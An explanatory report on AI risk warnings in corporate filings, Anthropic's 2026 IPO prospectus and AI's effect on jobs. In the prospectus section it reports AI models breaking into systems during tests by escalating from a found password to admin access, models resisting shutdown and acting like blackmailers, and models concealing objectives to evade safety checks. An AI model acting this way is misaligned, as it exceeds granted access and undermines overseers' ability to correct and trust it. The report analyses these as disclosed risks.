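In February 2024, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said investors benefit from AI disclosures "particularized to the company, not from boilerplate language". Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure how much of the text is boilerplate. They had an AI model rate each British passage on a three-level scale. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" would count as boilerplate. A statement that AI regulation might affect the company's compliance obligations would be moderate, because it names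 an area of risk but no mechanism or remedy. A substantive passage had to explain how the harm could arise and give concrete details, such as a budget and a deadline for making particular systems comply with the law.

In 2025, 41.2% of British reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively. Among the reports that mentioned it, about a tenth were substantive, a tenth were boilerplate and nearly four-fifths were moderate. Jaworski and Sutton warn that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective. Even so, the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the number of reports mentioning AI as a risk has grown enormously.

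A company can have good reasons to be vague about its AI risks. Describing its AI's weaknesses in detail may frighten investors or give evidence to people who want to sue it. Many boards are also new to the subject and may not have anything more precise to say. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025), written by lawyers for the National Law Review, defends the disclosures differently. It concedes that the drafting is "inherently defensive" but argues that the risks companies choose to highlight are still revealing. This is partly right, since companies are free to highlight failed AI projects rather than biased algorithms. However, the Conference Board and Deloitte counts disagree on which risks companies chose most often, which weakens the argument.

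Companies and investors disagree about how to improve risk disclosures. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants shorter risk sections, and ideas under discussion include a standard list of basic risks and more protection from lawsuits, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. Industry groups support more protection. The New York City Comptroller's Office replied that "liability drives reliability", according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. If the SEC put AI on a standard list, researchers could no longer use the share of companies mentioning it to judge what companies believe.

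### Do the warnings match what happens?

*Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, tested whether what US companies said about AI in their annual reports from 2010 to 2023 was related to what they did. Companies with a larger share of AI-skilled employees were more likely to discuss AI. Those that discussed it also had higher capital spending the following year, by about 6% of the average, even after the researchers allowed for the number of AI staff, company size and other differences. This is good evidence that the disclosures weren't all empty talk. But the results concern descriptions of how companies use AI, and they don't show that companies that warn about AI then spend more on safety, or less on AI.

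Cao and colleagues did study warnings separately, and found that the warnings predicted higher "tail risk", the danger of an extreme fall in a company's share price. They measured this partly from option prices, which reflect what investors will pay to insure against such a fall. Investors may have learned something new from the warnings, or riskier companies may simply have been more likely to write them. Only 1.2% of the reports in the sample contained an AI risk warning, so a company that wrote one stood out. Among large companies, 83% give such a warning, so it is much less useful for telling them apart.

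The same thing seems to have happened with cybersecurity. Early studies found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer a breach later. Research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the AI risks that companies disclosed with the harms that occurred. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm, from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. AI models did most of the classification, and people checked samples of it. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The company disclosed that type of risk both before and after in 44.5% of these cases, only afterwards in 5%, and never in half.

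Across the sample, companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or the concentration of power. Two incidents in November 2024 involving Google's owner, Alphabet, illustrate this difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

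Differences in how many risks companies list don't fully explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year, 29% of the harms to society would have matched an earlier warning by chance, compared with 1% in the real data. The companies were therefore selective, and mostly warned about harms that could cost them money. Tesla had warned about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly accidents involving driver-assistance features, which are central to its business. Amazon had done so for 8 of 150 incidents. A single failure may be too small to matter to Amazon's shareholders, so an omission doesn't prove that the company broke the rules.

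Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote. When a company had already disclosed the risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and edited it without adding anything about that risk after another 44%. In a stricter test, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for 307 incidents involving 21 US companies in the following year's filings. They found a specific description of four, or 1.3%, and a related legal consequence for three more. For most of the rest, the filings contained only general language about AI risk, often about a different technology or harm. The exceptions tended to be expensive. The property company Zillow reported losses of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise.

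Investors may nevertheless pay some attention to the warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, probably because the news surprises investors less. But a company can warn shareholders about a possible failure without doing anything to prevent it. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The settlement probably influenced that decision more than anything in Meta's annual report.

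### Who on the board understands AI

Directors' expertise may be one sign of how seriously a company takes AI risk, and few S&P 500 directors have disclosed expertise in AI. Their share rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, according to the same April 2026 release that gave the 83% figure. Over the same period, cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% and general technology expertise from 20% to 51%. Hawkins (2026), in *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, reports that 13% of S&P 500 companies have at least one director with AI expertise.

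Boards have been quicker to assign responsibility for AI than to disclose expertise in it. Korn Ferry's *AI's Risk-Reward Reckoning Hits the Boardroom* reports that 48% of the hundred largest US companies by revenue now name AI as part of the board's oversight of risk, triple the share a year earlier, and that 40% give the job to a particular committee, up from 11% in 2024. Korn Ferry recruits directors, so it could benefit if boards look for members who know AI. Changing a committee's duties is much easier than replacing its members, and a director without a technical background can still ask good questions or hire an adviser. At most large companies that warn shareholders about AI, no director has disclosed expertise in it, though some may know more than their companies disclose.

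## Extinction risk in Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, applied to sell its shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). The main part of its application, a Form S-1, is a prospectus for investors. In the prospectus's risk factors section, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern existed even "within our organization", Nolan reports.

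Reuters saw an early draft of the prospectus in September with about 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, so the draft doesn't show whether the company planned the warning before the public argument about extinction began.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Unlike an ordinary company, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's lasting benefit.

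### How the filing compares with others

The risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares this with SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI and went public in June 2026. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. Large US companies' annual reports average fewer than 14 pages of risk factors.

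Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when those companies went public. Quantinuum builds quantum computers, which few people consider an extinction risk, so a very long section doesn't necessarily indicate a very dangerous product. Companies going public have good reason to be thorough because they are liable for misleading omissions in the filing, even accidental ones.

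The content of Anthropic's risk warnings is more unusual than their length. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes", which implies that SpaceX's warnings were milder. SpaceX may have had less reason to discuss extinction, since its investors were also buying a rocket business.

OpenAI would make a better comparison, because it sells little besides AI and its chief executive has also warned of extinction, but its prospectus isn't public yet. The company filed for its IPO in June under a procedure that lets the SEC review a draft in private (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner. Semafor names Cooley, the law firm that publishes sample AI warnings,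 as one of two firms working on the listing.

### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic was most concerned about existential risk from AI systems that were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Systems that pursue the wrong goals or try to preserve themselves could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed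 that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown. Facebook's settlement with the SEC gave lawyers good reason to include such incidents.

Several warnings concern Anthropic's control over its own research. According to Nolan, the company told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the next model. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These two problems make each other worse, because a company that checks its models using research the models helped produce may not notice when the checks stop working.

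Anthropic said criminals had already used AI to find security holes, write malicious software and avoid detection. It said misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also raised the possibility of chemical weapons and of authoritarian governments using AI to control their citizens.

Anthropic also warned that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and destabilise world politics. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the prospectus covers job displacement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found neither kind of warning in the 50 annual reports they read.

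Anthropic said that a catastrophe involving AI might cost more than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. The company would have to pay any uninsured claims from its own assets. It had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). Victims would bear any losses the company couldn't pay.

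### How harm to humanity becomes harm to the business

Risk factors are written for investors, so Anthropic had to connect each danger to its own business. In one passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident involving any company's advanced AI, not just its own, could damage the whole industry's reputation, turn the public against AI, and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business".

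Suppose another developer's AI agent shuts down a hospital network and patients die. Lawmakers respond by requiring a licence for every advanced model, and Anthropic has to wait a year to release its next one, so its shareholders lose a year of revenue from that model. In a risk factor about such an event, Anthropic would warn investors about the lost revenue, and the patients' deaths would be relevant only as the cause.

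This reasoning works only for disasters that most people survive. After an extinction there would be no regulators to ban a product and no customers to cancel a contract. Shareholders would lose the same amount of money whether a disaster bankrupted Anthropic or killed everyone.

Anthropic also warned that its caution could hurt its business. It had refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and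 of customers delaying or abandoning purchases. Anthropic lost business because it refused uses of its technology that it objected to, which is stronger evidence of its beliefs than a warning is.

Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation".

### The November amendment

A company can amend its prospectus until the sale, and Anthropic did so several times. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first amendment, which added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. In that amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

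On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed help from AI was a large part of the reason. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei had called for the industry to slow down while the assessment was under way.

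In its second amendment, filed on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold. It based this judgement on how it expected future models to perform and on its general pace of progress, not on anything it had observed in its current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the statements don't contradict each other, because the safety document covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment is a forecast for Anthropic's research as a whole.

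The amendment matters because faster research leaves less time for safety work. In its original filing, Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Two weeks later, it told investors that it expected the kind of acceleration that could cause this. The revision was unusually quick, since most companies barely change their annual reports even after their AI has caused harm. Anthropic probably kept the text up to date partly because it is liable for the prospectus.

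Mowshowitz considers the same acceleration to be Anthropic's core business plan. He reports that Anthropic wants to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

Anthropic's finances would also make slowing down difficult. By the first amendment to its prospectus, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, according to Mills, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to afford them.

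### Was the prospectus candid?

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the disclosures as "unusually exhaustive". There is a good case for this view, since Anthropic named extinction as a risk, described break-ins by its own models and admitted that it might become worse at detecting misalignment. Jaworski and Sutton would probably classify the description of the break-ins as substantive, unlike most of the British warnings they rated.

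Ortutay reports that Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, credited US disclosure rules for this openness. The rules require companies to describe their risks clearly, but they applied equally to SpaceX, so Anthropic must have decided partly on its own to write about existential risk.

Mowshowitz has almost the opposite view from Mills. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The wording partly supports him. Anthropic writes of systems "allowed to operate" with great autonomy without saying who would allow them to, although it is one of the companies that will decide. The warning also gives no probability, although Amodei has given one in public.

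Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. An investor would learn more about what the company's leaders believe from their essays and interviews than from the risk factors.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus serves the wrong readers. He says it describes harms "as they might become a cost to Anthropic", and the public doesn't learn from it how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying too heavily on an algorithm. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills.

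Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", rather than cover a Dutch fraud algorithm in its prospectus, where it would be out of place. In the statement, Anthropic would report, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but he says that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts and not the results. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Without a similar penalty, a public statement could easily become as vague as the AI warnings in most annual reports.

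### The sale

On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the next day the company priced the shares at $83 and increased the number to 980 million, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

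The public offering was the largest ever at $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Oreskovic puts it at $79.4 billion. The difference of about $2 billion matches the value of the shares that existing shareholders had planned to sell, the proceeds of which do not go to Anthropic.

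The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement on the day Anthropic set its share price. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included both Max Tegmark, a physicist who has long warned about extinction from AI, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted such warnings.

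The timing drew attention to the statement but left investors very little time to reconsider. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading began the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The price dropped to about $97 within half an hour. *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17, still 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. AI shares in general had been falling that month. The sale succeeded despite the 93 pages of warnings and the statement, though nobody can know what the price would have been without them.

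### What the demand for shares reveals

Many of the people who paid $83 a share probably think the risk of extinction is small. An investor who believes, like most of the chief executives in the Yale poll, that AI could never destroy humanity would ignore the warning. But an investor who takes the warning seriously might also buy the shares, so a purchase doesn't prove that the buyer thinks the risk is small.

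One reason is that a single purchase makes almost no difference to the risk. An investor who bought 100 shares for $8,300 supplied about one ten-millionth of the money raised. If she had declined, someone else would probably have bought the shares, since demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number on offer. Together, the buyers gave Anthropic $79.4 billion to spend on developing AI, but none of them could have prevented this by not buying. Anyone who bought after trading began paid the previous owner, not Anthropic.

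Owning shares gives an outside investor little influence over safety at Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company that the seven founders control has 50.1% of the votes, so even if every outside shareholder wanted slower development, they could not outvote the founders.

Another reason is that money would be worthless after an extinction. Suppose that $83 in government bonds will grow to $100 in five years, while the investor expects an Anthropic share to be worth $120 on average if humanity survives. For simplicity, suppose that she cares only about the average payoff. If *p* is the probability of extinction, her expected payoffs are:

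- share: (1 − *p*) × $120
- bonds: (1 − *p*) × $100

With a 1% risk of extinction, the share is worth about $119 and the bonds about $99. With a 20% risk, they are worth $96 and $80. The share is worth 1.2 times as much as the bonds in both cases, so we can't infer *p* from the investor's choice between them. A high risk might lead her to spend the money now instead of investing it, but it gives her no reason to prefer bonds.

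The choice is different if people would survive the disaster. With a 20% chance of an accident that bankrupts Anthropic but leaves money as useful as before, the share is worth $96 on average and the bonds are still worth $100, so she would choose the bonds. Strong demand for the shares is therefore some evidence that buyers don't expect an accident or a government ban to ruin the company soon, but it is very weak evidence about extinction.

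An investor might even buy shares because she fears AI. Anthropic presented the offering as a step towards reducing the dangers, and someone who believes a careful developer should lead the industry could want Anthropic to have more money than its rivals. The signers of the Center for AI Safety's statement might share her view of the danger, but they would disagree with her about Anthropic.

The shares on sale also made up only about 5% of the company, so the price mostly reflects the views of the investors who most wanted them. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that many more people are likely to become owners through index funds, including those in their retirement plans. An index fund buys a company's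 shares because the company is in the index, so a worker with a retirement plan could soon own part of Anthropic without having an opinion about it.

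## Job losses in company forecasts, announcements and employment data

### How automation changes the number of jobs

Economists usually analyse automation by task rather than by job, because most jobs combine several tasks and AI rarely takes over all of them at once. When AI takes over some tasks, a firm needs fewer hours of human work for each product or service it sells. The firm's costs fall, and competition may force it to lower its prices. Customers may then buy more, which brings back some of the lost hours. AI can also create new tasks, such as checking its output.

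A hypothetical agency translates 1,000 contracts a year. Each contract takes ten hours, six for drafting and four for checking and talking to the client. Staff cost $40 an hour and other costs are $100 a contract, so each contract costs $500, and the agency charges the same amount. The agency then pays $20 a contract for AI to write the drafts. Checking takes an hour longer, so each contract needs five hours of work, and the cost and price fall to $320.

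What happens to jobs now depends on the customers. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is *e*, the agency's new hours are:

new hours = old hours × (5 ÷ 10) × (320 ÷ 500)^(−*e*)

| | Before AI | After AI, *e* = 0.5 | After AI, *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts a year | 1,000 | 1,250 | about 2,440 |
| Hours per contract | 10 | 5 | 5 |
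| Total hours | 10,000 | 6,250 | about 12,200 |
| Change in employment | – | −37.5% | +22% |

The agency has to double its sales to keep everyone employed, which requires an elasticity of about 1.55. If it faced no competition and kept the price at $500, sales would not grow and half the work would disappear. In the case where employment falls, the agency could keep everyone employed with 3,750 hours of new work, perhaps checking translations that clients have made with their own AI.

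Employment at one company can also change differently from employment across its industry. The cheapest translation agency may hire people because it is taking customers from its rivals, while translators as a whole lose work. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) cite a study of freelancers which found that ChatGPT reduced demand for writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24%.

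### What company leaders predict

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level office jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). The same warning included a rise in unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried in 2026 that the year's graduates could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years", even without a recession. Bill Gates has since said he was especially worried about young people because there would be fewer entry-level openings. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes both men.

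Executives expect much smaller changes when asked about their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Except in Australia, central banks ran the surveys, which helped them recruit real executives without paying them. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

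The executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise sales per employee by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. That output growth is only a little over half of what it would take to keep everyone employed. The average cut amounts to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. Executives at large firms expected bigger cuts, as did those in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The employees may be too hopeful, or executives may know of plans they haven't told their staff about.

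*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 748 senior financial executives at US companies over the same winter. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with answers weighted to match the economy by sector and company size. Large companies expected to lose workers and small ones to add a few. The executives expected the mix of jobs to change more than the total. Over three years, they expected routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points as a share of employment, while the share of engineers, data analysts and similar staff would grow.

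These averages are compatible with KPMG's finding that 35% of chief executives planned AI-related cuts in some areas. Among companies of equal size, if 35% each cut 2% of their staff and the rest cut nobody, the average cut is 0.7%.

The finance chiefs' earlier forecasts of sales, prices, costs and wages closely matched what happened at their firms. But those forecasts were for ordinary years, so they are little evidence of how well finance chiefs can predict the effects of a new technology. The executives in both surveys also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. Yotzov and colleagues add that the executives' forecasts leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet, and jobs created when people can buy more because AI has made them richer or products cheaper.

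Even so, a cut of 0.7% in three years is far smaller than what Amodei described. Part of the difference is that he was predicting what AI will be able to do, while the executives were predicting what their firms will do with it. Amodei sees models before the public does, but a retailer's finance chief knows better how long the company takes to replace an accounts system. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many may have known little about what the best systems could do.

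### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign so far that AI is affecting employment is among people in their early twenties. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to AI, which economists call exposure. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

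Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would have been 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, a shortfall of 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap is still widening. (The figures of 13% and 16% in earlier editions came from a different method, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms.)

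Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so AI had not caused widespread job losses. Young people's base pay changed little. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. An insurer that stops recruiting trainee claims handlers, for example, can shrink its claims department without announcing redundancies.

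Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude to do. They separated jobs in which AI mostly does the task from jobs in which it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the jobs where AI did the task but was flat or rising in those where it helped. High interest rates and remote work might also have reduced hiring after 2022, but neither would obviously produce this pattern, and adjusting for interest rates barely changed the results.

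Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. The pandemic disrupted these young people's studies, which may have made graduates less attractive to employers for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could hide part of AI's effect.

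The exposed occupations did much better than other occupations early in the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, and they have since dropped about 17 points below it. The end of the pandemic boom therefore explains the fall before November 2022 much better than the fall since.

A government survey casts more doubt on the 19% figure because it shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 13 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs in the ADP data, but only about 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. ADP's customers are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed jobs. Other government records show a pattern by age and industry similar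 to ADP's, and the comparison stops in 2024, but the national shortfall is probably smaller than 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused all of the decline.

### Why other researchers find little effect

In a 2025 study cited by Yotzov and colleagues, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that AI chatbots had had close to zero effect on earnings and employment in Denmark by 2024, both for individual workers and for workplaces.

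The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations across the American labour market, since large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers report broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update in October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

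Fairlie and Wu tested almost exactly what Fink had feared. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, to study recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among them did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

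These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of those young workers were in the two groups most exposed to AI in 2022. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers is about 1% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.011), spread over three and a half years. A measure of the whole economy could easily miss a change that small.

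Unemployment figures may not show a fall in hiring either. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and the official rate counts neither as unemployment. The Danish results go up to 2024, before the American gap reached its present size. Studies that follow people who already have jobs are also poorly suited to detecting a fall in hiring, because they leave out the people who were never hired.

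Estimates of AI's effect on jobs also depend on which groups researchers compare. If they compare occupations exposed to AI with other occupations, anything else that hurt programmers and clerks after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. They can instead compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, but a growing firm may both buy AI and hire people because business is good. A firm that uses AI may also take customers from one that doesn't, and the resulting job losses would appear at the firm without AI.

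Slower hiring might extend beyond young workers. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall, as the report acknowledges. The estimate also depends on the untestable assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate.

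US unemployment is still far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei warned of. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The five-year period in his warning ends in May 2030, so the prediction could still come true.

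### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They had blamed it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is two-thirds of all the cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023.

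Over the same period, however, total announced cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Government cuts, which had been exceptionally high in 2025, fell by 92%, but cuts by all other employers also fell by roughly a quarter. If AI layoffs had simply added to the usual ones, the total would have risen. Either other causes of layoffs became much less common in 2026, or some companies blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

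The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November. Procter & Gamble may account for much of the increase. It announced in November that it would eliminate 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger counted the whole plan at once, many of the jobs in November's total will not disappear for years.

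Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Until then, most of the companies blaming AI had been in technology. Insurers and makers of household goods have less to gain from advertising AI than companies that sell it, so their statements about AI and job cuts are slightly more believable.

A company with weak sales may blame AI for job cuts to impress investors, which critics call "AI washing". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, on the claim that AI is replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data". According to the article, a company's plan looks a lot like ordinary cost-cutting if the company can't say which work its AI will change.

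Other companies have reasons to keep quiet about AI. In an August 2025 poll, 71% of Americans feared that AI would cause permanent job losses, so a company that admits to replacing people with AI may anger customers and politicians. Its remaining staff may also become less willing to help it automate more work. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*. Amazon's explanation may well be true, since companies cut layers of management long before AI.

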